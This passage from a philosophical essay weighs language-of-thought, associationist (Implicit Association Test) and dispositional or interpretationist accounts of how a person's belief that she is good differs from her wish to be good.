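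- Logical operators: there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity: the mind can use the representation in reasoning automatically, without the help of a natural language.
- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no specific shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't require all six properties, but they predict that the properties tend to occur together. That would be surprising if there were no language of thought, because the evidence for one property can look quite unlike the evidence for another. For example, there is no obvious reason why a system with discrete parts should also represent abstract categories.

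One of their main cases is the *object file*, a temporary record that the visual system keeps of an object it is tracking. People can follow a moving object while its colour changes, or even when they have forgotten the colour, so the part that stands for the object doesn't depend on the part that stands for the colour. They can also forget whether a book was open and still remember its colour. Sometimes they make swapping errors, remembering a feature of one object as belonging to another, which suggests that the feature has its own representation that can attach to different objects. Object files seem to hold abstract content too. If a picture of an apple appears on an object and then vanishes, people respond faster when the word "apple" appears on that object than when it appears on another, even after the objects have moved. Related pairs such as bread and butter do not produce this benefit,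 so association alone doesn't explain it.

This is good evidence that brains bind properties to individuals, at least for a few seconds. It is less informative about Ruth, because an object file records what a thing looks like and contains nothing like wanting. People also don't have to track themselves visually, as they do objects on a screen.

The second case is closer to "I am good", because it concerns whether people take someone to be good or bad. Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham (2021) had participants read about strangers with invented names. For example, participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. Then one of the shapes appeared. The researchers measured attitudes with direct questions and with the Implicit Association Test, which infers an evaluation from how quickly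 people sort names and words into categories. If the quick evaluation came only from association, it should have been neutral, since Ibbonif had appeared with one good word and one bad word. Instead, the evaluation depended on which shape participants had seen. When they read only that a purple pentagon would show Ibbonif to be malicious, and no shape followed, they formed no negative evaluation. In another version, only participants who accepted a logical fallacy when asked about it directly made the same mistake in their quick evaluations.

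The result is hard to explain if the mind only links words that occur together. But it is stronger evidence about how people form an evaluation than about how they store it. A participant could reason from the sentence and the shape to the conclusion that Ibbonif is malicious, then store only a link between his name and something bad. The version with no shape is more informative, because participants evidently understood "if" as a conditional and did not come to associate the name with "malicious". But they were reading English sentences, so some of the structure may have come from the English.

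### What the critics dispute

In *Putting relating at the core of language-of-thought*, one of 30 commentaries published with the article, De Houwer (2023) proposes that a propositional representation is a unit of information with relational content, and that this property makes the other six possible. This seems to suit Ruth's two thoughts, which differ in how they relate her to goodness. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that content can be relational even when the vehicle has no parts. A lantern in a tower can mean that the British are approaching the shore of Massachusetts, although no part of the lantern stands for the British or for the shore. They argue that we can't explain what it means for a state to represent the relation explicitly without bringing back predicate-argument structure and role-filler independence. Their reply seems right, so an experiment may show that people's beliefs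 about themselves carry information about relations without settling whether those beliefs have parts.

Logical operators are the most disputed of the six. In a common test, an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups and shows that one is empty. Many animals and two-year-old children then choose the other cup, as if they had reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B". But they could succeed without "or" or "not", by thinking that the treat may be in A and that it may be in B, then dropping the first thought when A turns out to be empty. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey therefore hid one treat in each of two pairs of cups. When one cup is shown to be empty, its partner must hold a treat, while either of the other two cups may be empty. Three- and five-year-olds passed this test, but children of two and a half did not. Carey (2023) concludes that there is no good evidence for this kind of deduction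 without language. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues respond that the task strains young children's memory, and that a grey parrot named Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial, when chance was 33 per cent, though they agree that the debate is still open. If Carey is right, adults may still reason with inner sentences, but they may have acquired "if" and "not" by learning a language as children.

In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) denies that even adult thinking fits the hypothesis well. He argues that people find reasoning by rules much harder than they should if they thought in logical symbols. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how the mind manages its beliefs, not to the format of the beliefs. They can also cite experiments in which logic affects people who are trying to ignore it. When asked only whether "Penguins fly" is believable,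 people take longer to reject it if it follows from the premises, "All birds fly" and "Penguins are birds", than if it doesn't follow from the premises they are given. So a theory of belief has to explain why adults seem to register logical form quickly and still reason badly.

Chalmers (2023) raises a different doubt in *The computational and the representational language-of-thought hypotheses*. He accepts that thoughts have structure but rejects the further claim that thinking is computation over symbols, and he thinks Quilty-Dunn and colleagues have defended only the first claim. They answer that combining representations is already a kind of computation, whatever the brain does at a lower level. The distinction between structure and symbolic computation means that Ruth's belief could have a part for herself and a part for goodness even if nothing in her brain manipulates symbols as a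 conventional computer does.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues admit that they don't know whether the six properties make something a language of thought or are only signs of a deeper mechanism. They also accept that minds use images, maps and associations as well as sentences. This is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because representations in those other formats might also have two or three of the properties. And even if the hypothesis is right about object files, Ruth's beliefs about herself could be in a different format.

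### Thoughts about others and thoughts about oneself

Fodor called systematicity "a contingent feature of thought", so people's thinking could turn out to be less systematic than he supposed. Kent Johnson argued in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) that not even language is systematic in the sense the argument needs, because words of the same general kind can't always replace each other. In English, one can say "the sleeping child" but not "the asleep child". A defender can answer that everyone knows what thought "the asleep child" would express, so the gap is in English grammar and not in thought. But if our main evidence that thought is systematic is that people understand rearranged sentences, gaps in language weaken that evidence. The more modest claim that people can rearrange a great many of their thoughts remains, and it still needs an explanation.

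Thoughts about oneself seem to fit the modest claim. If Ruth hears someone describe a colleague as conscientious and learns what the word means, she can immediately wonder whether she is conscientious herself, without learning the idea again for her own case. Here too, the transfer may depend partly on having the English word. The evidence would be more convincing if the same transfer occurred in people who had learned to recognise a trait without having a name for it.

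A severely depressed man may believe that his brother is good but be unable to believe it of himself. If systematicity only concerns which thoughts a person can entertain, he is not a counterexample, since he understands "I am good" well enough to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, however, extends the explanation to every attitude, so that whoever can believe that John loves Mary has the capacity to believe that Mary loves John. To apply this to the depressed man, one has to say that he has the capacity but something else, such as his mood, prevents him from using it. That may well be true, but then his actual beliefs can't show whether "my brother is good" and "I am good" have a part in common.

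The parallel between self and others does not hold for wanting. Suppose Ruth believes that her brother wants to be good. Her belief box contains WANT(BROTHER, GOOD(BROTHER)). Replacing BROTHER with SELF gives WANT(SELF, GOOD(SELF)), which is still in the belief box. This is the belief that she wants to be good, which Martin also has, although he doesn't want to be good. Ruth's desire to be good is GOOD(SELF) in the desire box. Replacing SELF with BROTHER there gives Ruth's desire that her brother be good, not a desire of his. So the 36 thoughts in the earlier example, including "I want to be good", are all things that Ruth might believe. Her ability to think about what other people want lets her form the belief that she wants to be good, but the desire itself requires a sentence in the desire box.

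## The case for association: the self as a network of linked concepts

An associationist can explain a good deal of what Ruth thinks and feels about herself without appealing to inner sentences. On this view, her memory holds concepts of herself, of other people and groups, and of attributes such as honest, tired, good and bad. Links of varying strength connect these concepts, and when one becomes active, it tends to activate those it is strongly linked to. Ruth has high self-esteem if thinking of herself readily brings something good to mind.

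Greenwald, Banaji and colleagues (2002), in *A Unified Theory of Implicit Attitudes, Stereotypes, Self-Esteem, and Self-Concept*, define four familiar notions from social psychology as links:

- Self-esteem: a link between the self and good or bad
- Self-concept: links between the self and other attributes, such as being athletic or being a professor
- Attitude: a link between a group or other social object and good or bad
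- Stereotype: a link between a group and some other attribute

"Attitude" here means liking or disliking, as it usually does in psychology, not a relation between a person and a proposition. Self-esteem also includes indirect links between the self and good. If Ruth links herself with honesty, and honesty with good, this contributes to her self-esteem.

In this theory, links run in both directions and differ only in strength. Greenwald and colleagues drew on the balance theory that Fritz Heider developed in the 1940s and 1950s, which had one kind of link for liking something and another for belonging together with it. They deliberately merged the two so that their theory would cover more cases. But "I am good" and "I want to be good" seem to call for different kinds of link, which the simplified theory doesn't have.

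### The triangle of self, group and good

The theory's main principle, also called balance, is that the link between two concepts should grow stronger when both are linked to a third. Ruth links herself with women and with good, so she should come to link women with good. On its own, this principle would eventually link everything with everything. Greenwald and colleagues therefore add that a concept does not easily acquire links to two opposites, such as good and bad. If circumstances keep pushing it towards both, it tends to split. In their example, someone's beloved sibling marries a criminal, and the concept of the spouse splits into a bad past criminal and a good present partner.

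The balance principle gives a prediction that can be worked out with signs. Let I be how much more strongly a person links herself with women than with men, E how much more strongly she links herself with good than with bad, and F how much more strongly she links good with women than with men. A negative value means that the opposite link is stronger. The prediction is

F = b₀ + b₁(I × E) + error,

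where b₁ is positive. The sign of F should then follow from the other two signs:

| Self and women (I) | Self and good (E) | Women and good (F) |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | + |
| + | − | − |
| − | + | − |
| − | − | + |

Ruth is in the top row. The theory predicts that a woman with low self-esteem will think less well of women, that a man with high self-esteem will favour men, and that a man who links himself with bad will favour women. If either I or E is zero, the product is zero and the theory predicts no preference.

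Greenwald and colleagues report that this pattern appeared strongly when they measured the links with the Implicit Association Test, but not when they asked people directly. In an earlier study of 62 women, *Implicit Self-esteem* (Farnham, Greenwald and Banaji, 1999) found a correlation of 0.34 between self-esteem and preference for women, both measured with the test. As the theory predicts, the correlation depended on how strongly the women linked themselves with being female, but this result was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.03).

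The pattern does not look like logical inference. If Ruth is a woman and Ruth is good, it follows that at least one woman is good, but nothing follows about women in general. Links that spread value from the self to whatever is close to it would explain why people still move from "I am good" to "women are good". But the theory makes the same prediction for a woman who links herself with good only because she wants to be good. The signs in the triangle are the same, even though "I am a woman, and I want to be good" gives her no reason to think well of women.

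### How the self-esteem test works

The Implicit Association Test measures how easily people can give the same response to two categories. Farnham and colleagues compare it to sorting playing cards. Putting spades and clubs in one pile and hearts and diamonds in the other is easy, because one can sort by colour. Putting clubs with hearts and spades with diamonds takes more thought. In their self-esteem version, participants first supplied facts about themselves, such as their name, home town and telephone number, and chose similar items that did not apply to them. Words then appeared one at a time on a screen, and participants sorted each with a left or right key:

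1. They practised sorting pleasant words from unpleasant ones.
2. They practised sorting "me" words from "not-me" words.
3. They did both at once, with one key for "me" and pleasant words and the other for "not-me" and unpleasant words.
4. The "me" and "not-me" categories changed sides, and participants practised the new arrangement.
5. They did both at once again, now with one key for "me" and unpleasant words and the other for "not-me" and pleasant words.

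Half of the participants did the two combined tasks in the opposite order, because people tend to be faster at whichever comes first. The score is the average response time when "me" shares a key with unpleasant words, minus the average when it shares one with pleasant words. Participants were about 327 milliseconds slower on average with the unpleasant pairing, a very large effect. When "me" shared a key with pleasant words, sorting both kinds of word was about as easy as sorting one kind alone.

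In the version sold by the test-software company Millisecond, described in its *Self-Esteem IAT*, each combined task has 60 trials, in blocks of 20 and 40. A participant who presses the wrong key sees a red X and has to correct the response. The software computes a "d-score" for each block length and averages the two. A d-score divides the difference in speed by how much the person's response times vary, so that slow and erratic responders don't get large scores for that reason alone.

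The score compares two pairs of links and does not isolate the link between self and good. With made-up link strengths from 0 to 10, it works roughly like this:

(me–pleasant + others–unpleasant) − (me–unpleasant + others–pleasant).

If Ruth's strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 6, in that order, her result is 12 − 8 = 4. If Martin's are 5, 7, 5 and 3, his result is also 12 − 8 = 4. Ruth thinks warmly of herself and fairly well of others, while Martin is neutral about himself and thinks badly of others. Greenwald and colleagues say that the measure is relative, which suits their theory because the theory makes predictions about opposed pairs of concepts, but the measure is less suitable for finding out how good Ruth thinks she is.

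The test's pleasant words include "joy" and "happy", and its unpleasant words include "agony" and "gloom". Someone could link herself with joy and still have a low opinion of her own character. The test also has no keys that distinguish being from wanting to be, so a participant's responses can't show whether she thinks she is happy or wants to be.

### What speed can show

Associationists treat fast responses as evidence for their view because activation is supposed to spread along a strong link without effort or intention. De Houwer, Van Dessel and Moran (2020), in *Attitudes beyond associations*, describe the experiment by Russell Fazio and colleagues (1986) that made the idea influential. A word such as "happy" flashed just before a second word, which participants had to judge as good or bad. They were faster when the two matched, as with "happy" and "flowers", than when they clashed,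 as with "happy" and "cancer". They had almost no time to think about the first word, and judging it was not their task. Thoughts about the self can show similar effects. Farnham and colleagues cite a study in which doing a second task at the same time made it harder for people without depression to judge negative words about themselves, but had less effect on depressed people. This is what one would expect if negative thoughts about themselves came to depressed people automatically.

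A fast test also gives people little chance to present themselves favorably. Scores on self-esteem questionnaires correlate with tendencies toward self-deception and impression management, so Farnham and colleagues doubt that questionnaires measure self-esteem alone. Their own test correlated only weakly with the questionnaires, and they suggest that it avoids this distortion. But a test that measured something other than self-esteem would also correlate weakly with them. Albarracín, Hart and McCulloch, in *Associating Versus Proposing or Associating What We Propose*, a 2006 comment, point out that implicit measures don't correlate highly with one another either. That would be odd if they all measured the strength of the same link.

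Even if the test measures something automatic, it may not be a link. De Houwer and colleagues argue that people can retrieve a proposition automatically once they have formed it. Most adults, for example, can recall that Paris is the capital of France without working it out. If Ruth's memory contains the sentence GOOD(SELF), she could retrieve it just as automatically, and she would find it easy to press one key for both "me" and "pleasant". Her speed is therefore evidence that she isn't deliberating, but it doesn't show whether she has retrieved a sentence or followed a link.

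### Activation first, truth afterwards

Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen developed the associative-propositional evaluation model, which gives links and propositions different roles. In *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (2018), they stress that the model has two processes but only one memory network. First, a stimulus activates linked concepts, whether or not the person thinks the links reflect the truth. This produces a spontaneous good or bad feeling, which suggests a belief such as "I like this". The person then treats the belief as true unless it conflicts with other things she is considering at the time. If it does, she has to give up one of the conflicting beliefs or find further information that reconciles them.

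Suppose that Ruth's teachers criticised her for years, so that thinking of herself activates "bad" more than "good". The theory would explain how she can think "I am good" with little warmth:

1. She thinks of herself, and the link to "bad" produces a slight unease.
2. The unease suggests the belief that she is bad.
3. She also believes that she keeps her promises and treats people fairly, and that bad people don't.
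4. These beliefs conflict, and she rejects the one that says she is bad.
5. She concludes that she is good, but the unease remains, because rejecting a belief does not remove the link behind it.

Ruth would score high on a self-esteem questionnaire and low on the Implicit Association Test. Her brother might do the reverse. His parents praised him constantly, so he can still feel warmly towards himself even though he recently cheated a friend and concluded that he is not a good man.

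The theory also predicts how such feelings change. Denying a thought activates the concepts in it, so if Ruth tells herself "I am not bad", her unease may not lessen and could even get worse. Affirming "I am good" should work better, because it activates "self" together with "good". A theory that covered only beliefs and their logical relations would give no obvious reason to expect this difference.

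Albarracín and colleagues raise a difficulty for Gawronski and Bodenhausen's theory. In an experiment by Jodene Baccus and colleagues (2004), conditioning raised people's implicit self-esteem but did not change their explicit self-esteem. Most people like to think well of themselves, so we would expect them to trust a warm feeling about themselves. Gawronski and Bodenhausen could answer that the participants had other beliefs that conflicted with the feeling. That is possible, but unless someone identifies those beliefs independently, the theory can explain almost any gap between the two measures this way.

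The two-process theory also isn't purely associative. To notice that "I am bad" conflicts with "I keep my promises, and bad people don't", Ruth has to represent more than that these concepts go together. At best, the theory shows that links between concepts explain how she feels about herself, but it relies on propositions to explain what she concludes.

### Are the quick reactions beliefs after all?

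Eric Mandelbaum, who co-wrote *The best game in town*, thinks that even the quick reactions have sentence-like structure. His *Attitude, Inference, Association* (2014) discusses implicit bias, the quick evaluations people make of social groups. If a bias is an association, he argues, it should change through counterconditioning (repeatedly pairing the group with pleasant things, for example) or extinction (ending the pairing that produced it), but not through rational argument. He maintains that argument and new information do affect such biases, and concludes that the biases are structured beliefs.

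The argument also applies to the self. Ruth receives a harsh letter about her conduct and feels bad about herself. She then learns that it was meant for a neighbour with a similar name, and the feeling goes. She has had no new pleasant experiences to pair with herself, and the news helps only because it implies that the criticism was not about her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias*, Alex Madva replies that associative states can also form and change rapidly. If so, the suddenness of Ruth's relief is weak evidence against association. To explain why her feeling changed in the direction the news supported, though, an associationist also needs a process by which the meaning of the news alters the links. Gawronski and Bodenhausen's theory includes such a process, since affirming a proposition can create or activate a link. They add that showing that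 propositions can influence quick evaluations doesn't rule out other influences. So Mandelbaum has good evidence that reasoning affects quick reactions, but weaker evidence that people store those reactions as sentences.

Neil Levy's reply concedes more, arguing that implicit attitudes may have propositional structure without being beliefs. The Brains Blog's *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* defends a similar view. It agrees with Mandelbaum that associations alone can't explain some of the data, because implicit attitudes support transitions that resemble inferences. But it argues that implicit attitudes, unlike beliefs, don't make a systematic and predictable difference to what people do.

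If Ruth calmly judges that she is good yet has a quick negative reaction to herself, Mandelbaum can say she has two contradictory beliefs, one of which she doesn't know about. On Levy's view, she may have one belief and another state with similar parts that only occasionally affects her behaviour. Mandelbaum and Levy disagree about what counts as a belief, whereas Madva disagrees with Mandelbaum about structure. But the debate is mostly about biases towards groups, and Ruth knows far more about herself than most people know about a group they are biased against. Her self-evaluations could be more structured than such biases, or simply better rehearsed.

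### One link and two thoughts

De Houwer objects that "I am good" and "I want to be good" are different propositions that share the same link between "self" and "good". Remue, De Houwer and colleagues used this point in *Self-esteem revisited* to explain some puzzling findings. In an earlier study, depressed and non-depressed people had similarly positive self-esteem scores on the Implicit Association Test. In some other studies, formerly depressed people even scored higher than people who had never been depressed. If the test measures a link between self and good, its scores might reflect how good some participants think they are and how good others want to be.

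An associationist can't distinguish "I am good" from "I want to be good" by varying the strength of the link between "self" and "good". If a link of 0.9 meant the first and a link of 0.5 meant the second, someone mildly confident that she was good would have the same link as someone who wanted to be good. The associationist could add a concept of wanting and link it to both "self" and "good". But the same three concepts would also be active in someone who thinks that good people want her on their committee.

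Albarracín and colleagues suggest that propositions are associations in which order matters. In an ordinary association, "self" and "good" go together in no particular order, while in a proposition one comes before the other. They compare this with remembering a series of digits, which is harder when the digits must be recalled in order. Order would help distinguish "Ruth trusts her brother" from "her brother trusts Ruth", but it can't distinguish being good from wanting to be good if both consist of "self" followed by "good". If wanting is a third item in the sequence, the result begins to look like a sentence.

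The thoughts "I am good" and "I want to be good" may share a link and differ in how the rest of the mind uses it, as the two-attitudes analysis would suggest. De Houwer's objection would then fail, because memory would not have to store the difference as information about a relation. But Ruth might want to be good without believing that she is, while her mother both wants to be good and believes that she is. Something has to determine whether the link guides each woman's expectations, her efforts or both. A marker on the link could do this, but the link would then be a labelled association.

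### When labels turn links into sentences

The associationist's best reply is the two-labels analysis, in which Ruth has one link labelled "is" and another labelled "wants to be". De Houwer and colleagues trace labelled associations to John Anderson and Gordon Bower's work on memory (1973), and give the example of adding "loves" to the link between John and Mary. Ruth's two links can differ in strength, and a weak "is" link with a strong "wants to be" link describes someone with low actual and high ideal self-esteem better than any single link could.

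De Houwer and colleagues object that labelling the links doesn't explain where the labels come from, that labels aren't themselves associations, and that a label such as "loves" doesn't specify who loves and who is loved. The last objection is the easiest to answer. If the processes that use the link treat its two ends differently, the direction of the arrow can specify the roles, with the lover always at the tail. The brain would then need some way to represent the arrow's direction, and it would also have to keep several labelled links apart when they are active together. The first two objections are harder to answer, because learning that "self" and "good" often occur together would not supply the label "wants to be".

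Some thoughts need more than a label and an arrow. Suppose Ruth thinks that her mother wants her to be good. The wanting doesn't connect her mother with goodness, or her mother with Ruth. It connects her mother with Ruth's being good, so the network needs a node that stands for that whole state of affairs. Call it N:

mother —wants→ N
N —who→ self
N —what→ good

These three links correspond part by part to the inner sentence WANT(MOTHER, GOOD(SELF)). The diagram and the sentence both have a reusable part for Ruth, a reusable part for goodness and a way of placing one thought inside another. The labels distinguish the two thoughts for Ruth only if they affect what she infers or does. If they also control which conclusions she draws, the diagram is a way of writing the sentence, and an associationist who accepts it has accepted structured belief.

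Gawronski and Bodenhausen would be content with this result. Their network has concepts such as "aspirin" and "headache" at a lower level, and higher-level concepts specify that aspirin relieves headaches. They consider it a matter of terminology whether to call this associative or propositional. De Houwer and colleagues call a state propositional if it carries information about a relation and can be true or false, even if it consists entirely of links. But they doubt that existing networks can form new relations as flexibly as people do. Gawronski and Bodenhausen answer that better networks may be able to, which is reasonable but gives no evidence that they will.

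The associative view remains distinctive in its account of learning. Gawronski and Bodenhausen hold that someone who reads that aspirin relieves headaches may also acquire a plain link between aspirin and headaches, and so feel slightly negative about aspirin even though she knows that it helps. Experiments on this kind of effect have given mixed results. If Gawronski and Bodenhausen are right, a person who spent years wanting to be good, and thinking of herself and goodness together, could acquire a plain link between "self" and "good" alongside her desire. She might then feel some warmth towards herself, and get a positive score on the Implicit Association Test, while still believing that she was not good.

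## The case against inner structure: beliefs as dispositions, interpretations or maps

On both the inner-sentence and labelled-link accounts, the difference between "I am good" and "I want to be good" lies in Ruth's memory. But people attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without knowing how memory works, or that the mind had anything to do with the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an alien, or a future AI, that settles among humans and seems to have subtle opinions about the American constitution and how to appease its in-laws. Most of us would be inclined to call it a real believer, whatever was going on inside it. If we would be right, a belief doesn't need an inner state whose parts match the parts of what one believes.

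### Saying it and living it

*Dispositionalism* is the view that having a belief is just having certain dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water. Early dispositionalists often counted only outward behaviour, which makes their version easy to refute. A patient who can't move or speak still has beliefs, and a flatterer may treat the president as good and wise while believing the opposite.

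Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), defends a broader version that includes dispositions to feel and think. He proposes that each belief has a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to offer beer to a thirsty guest, to feel surprised if the fridge turns out to have none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. For Ruth's two thoughts, the stereotypes might include these dispositions:

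| | "I am good" | "I want to be good" |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Says so if a close friend asks | Makes amends after hurting someone |
| Feeling | Is surprised to learn that she acted badly | Is ashamed to learn that she acted badly |
| Thought | Infers that someone who calls her cruel is mistaken | Works out how to be fairer next time |

Ruth believes that she is good if she matches the stereotype for that belief closely enough, in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and a person can have an excuse for not showing one. A modest woman may never say that she is good, just as a stingy man may not mention that he has beer. Ruth's belief that she is good differs from her desire to be good because they are different patterns of dispositions, and neither pattern requires an inner part that stands for "am" or "want to be".

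Helen says, sincerely and after some thought, that she is a good person. But she takes the blame for accidents that had nothing to do with her, assumes that friends who praise her don't really know her, and feels like a fraud when someone trusts her with a secret. Schwitzgebel describes a similar case, in which Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend over lunch, yet feels afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Geraldine is confident in some situations that he smokes and in others that he doesn't, which is different from being moderately confident, as one might be about the outcome of an election. Schwitzgebel holds that she is in between believing and not believing, and that once we know all her dispositions, there is nothing more to find out about what she really believes.

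Helen need not be deceiving herself, because she could know that she lives as if she were not good. Similarly, Juliet in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* expects less wit from a black cashier, but she may know this and try to correct it. Those whom Schwitzgebel calls intellectualists would say that Helen still believes that she is good, because sincerely endorsing a statement is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Schwitzgebel's *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021) argues for requiring a full believer to "walk the walk" as well, because this standard directs our attention to what matters most about belief. By that standard, Helen could answer a questionnaire sincerely and still give a misleading picture of what she believes.

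There are at least two other ways to describe Helen. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, would say that she has two contradictory beliefs, which her mind stores separately and uses on different occasions. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, argues that a person's confidence can change sharply with context. On his view, Helen may be quite sure that she is good while talking about it, and much less sure when a friend confides in her.

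Schwitzgebel, in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), replies that attributing contradictory beliefs to someone adds nothing useful. To make sense of the attribution, we have to explain in which respects she acts as if she believes one thing and in which respects the other, and then we have already described her dispositions. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's claim does add something testable. Other things being equal, they expect people to judge a sentence faster if they have stored the belief than if they have to infer it. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127 than that there are eight. If Helen recognised "I am not good" as quickly as her other settled opinions, that would be some evidence that she had stored it, although a strong association could also make her fast.

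### Whether dispositions explain anything

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mainly object that dispositionalism describes what believers do without explaining it. Fragility alone never breaks a glass, since something also has to hit it. In the same way, they argue, a disposition can't cause behaviour without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, as the structure of glass underlies its fragility. But if that is a brain state, there seems to be no single kind of brain state that goes with each belief. If it is a psychological state, the obvious candidate is a mental representation, and then it is the representation that explains the behaviour.

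They illustrate the complaint with an old experiment on sorting cards. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are not diamonds and not hearts, although both groups pick out the same cards. If the second group's beliefs about the task contain "not" twice, the extra work is easy to understand. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to be slow, but that only repeats the result.

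Another of their examples involves the belief that one is good. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants spend time turning knobs, 90 degrees at a go, until each was back where it started. The researchers then asked them to tell the next participants that the task was fun, and paid them either $1 or $20 for doing so. Later, the people who had received $1 said that they liked the task more than those who had received $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this as a conflict between beliefs:

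1. I am good.
2. A good person doesn't lie for no real reason.
3. I said that the task was fun, and I had no real reason to lie about it.
4. The task was boring.

Holding all four beliefs is unpleasant because together they are contradictory. The participants who got $1 relieved the discomfort by giving up the fourth. Those who got $20 didn't have to, because $20 was a lot of money in 1959 and gave them a reason to lie. This explanation works well if "I am good" is a premise that can conflict with other premises, as it would be in a language of thought.

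But the researchers did not establish that the participants were reasoning from that premise. Daryl Bem suggested in the 1960s that people work out their own attitudes by observing what they do, so a participant who had praised the task for a dollar might conclude that she must have enjoyed it. Another possibility bears on Ruth. Someone who wants to be good, but isn't sure that she is, would also dislike the thought that she had lied for a dollar, and so would have a motive for deciding that the task was fun. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the participants believed "I am good" or only wanted to be good.

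Schwitzgebel's reply to the general complaint is that a deep explanation is better only if we have one. Nobody insists that extraverts must have an internal switch set to "E" because we couldn't otherwise explain why they like parties. Something inside extraverts does account for their behaviour, but we needn't define extraversion by a guess about what it is. He allows that everyone who believes P might turn out to have an inner representation of P. In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he says he would abandon dispositionalism if science found the structure a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

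Schwitzgebel also thinks that stored sentences create what he calls, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, the Problem of Causal Specification. Ruth finds a wallet and hands it in. She believes that she is good, that she is honest, that she is honest about money, and that she usually returns what she finds. If each of these beliefs is a separate item in her memory, there should be an exact answer to which of them made her act. The list could go on almost indefinitely, and Schwitzgebel finds it implausible that some precise selection from it caused her to act. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are less troubled by such questions, and leave it to experiments to discover which beliefs a person has stored and which she could merely infer.

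Schwitzgebel's reply is enough to defend a definition of belief that doesn't mention inner sentences, but it gives no reason to think that Ruth's brain lacks them. Dispositionalists can be neutral about what is inside a believer, so their view is compatible with every theory of how a brain distinguishes "I am good" from "I want to be good".

### Belief as the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson start from the same everyday practice, but they look at how a belief fits into an interpretation of the whole person. In Dennett's method, the *intentional stance*, we predict what something will do by assuming it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. If this works reliably for Ruth, and the best interpretation of her includes the belief that she is good, she has that belief.

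Dennett's best-known example is a chess program. A rival programmer complained that it thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency was a by-product of everything else the program did. People often retell the story with "wants to" in place of "thinks it should", and the queen's moves fit both versions equally well.

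Fodor answered that a mind can follow a rule without having a sentence for it. Another reply is that the program can't consider whether its supposed belief is true, or combine it with the news that its next opponent is good at trapping queens, whereas Ruth can question the thought that she is good and combine it with other information. The program is a convincing example of a belief attributed with no sentence behind it, but what it has is more like Helen's habit of taking the blame than a belief that someone reasons from.

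Davidson's interpreter has a harder job than Dennett's, because she has to work out what a speaker believes and what his words mean at the same time. Davidson imagines that a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls are similar two-masted boats, so the friend may have mistaken one for the other, or he may use the word differently. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. If Ruth's brother cheerfully describes how he cheated a friend and adds "I'm good", a charitable interpreter would probably take him to mean that he is good at cheating.

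The trouble is that different interpretations can fit the same evidence. Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis used in his argument about desire, gives an exact example. As before, C is Ruth's confidence in a proposition and V is how much she values its being true, with 0 for something that is no news at all. Here are two descriptions of her:

| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
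| Confidence that she is good | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value of being good | 1 | 0.67 |
| Value of not being good | −1 | −2 |

The second description comes from the first by the formulas

C′(X) = C(X) × (1 + V(X)/2) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + V(X)/2).

As long as V stays above −2, V′ rises with V, so the two descriptions rank every proposition in the same order. (Ethan Bolker's work in the 1960s showed which changes of this kind leave a person's preferences the same.) An interpreter who knows only Ruth's preferences can't tell whether she is evenly divided about her own goodness, or fairly confident of it and more afraid of being bad. One interpreter can attribute to her opinion of herself part of what another attributes to her desires.

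Davidson compared such choices with the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, where two sets of numbers record the same facts. Dennett similarly accepts that there may be no further fact that settles which of two equally successful interpretations is right. This is harder to accept about Ruth than about temperature, because most people would think there is a real difference between her being 50 and 75 per cent sure that she is good. An interpreter can narrow the choice by looking beyond preferences, for instance at how surprised Ruth is when someone calls her unkind. But the more two interpretations agree about what Ruth does, says and feels, the less an interpretationist can say about what would make one of them wrong.

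Some philosophers think that whether something has beliefs depends partly on what is inside it. Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that answers every remark by looking up a reply in an enormous table that its programmers wrote in advance. It could claim to be good as convincingly as Ruth does, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Dennett replied that no such machine could exist because the table would be far too large, so anything that behaved like Ruth would have to produce its answers in a more complex way. If he is right, successful interpretation is good evidence of complex processing, but it doesn't show whether that processing uses one part for Ruth and another for goodness.

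### Propositions as a scale

Davidson's comparison with temperature leads back to the measurement view, on which clauses such as "that she is good" index states of mind as numbers index weights. Robert Matthews developed it at length in *The Measure of Mind* (2007). How much a number can tell us about a thing depends on the scale. For weight, the numbers have to satisfy two conditions:

- m(a) ≥ m(b) if and only if a is at least as heavy as b
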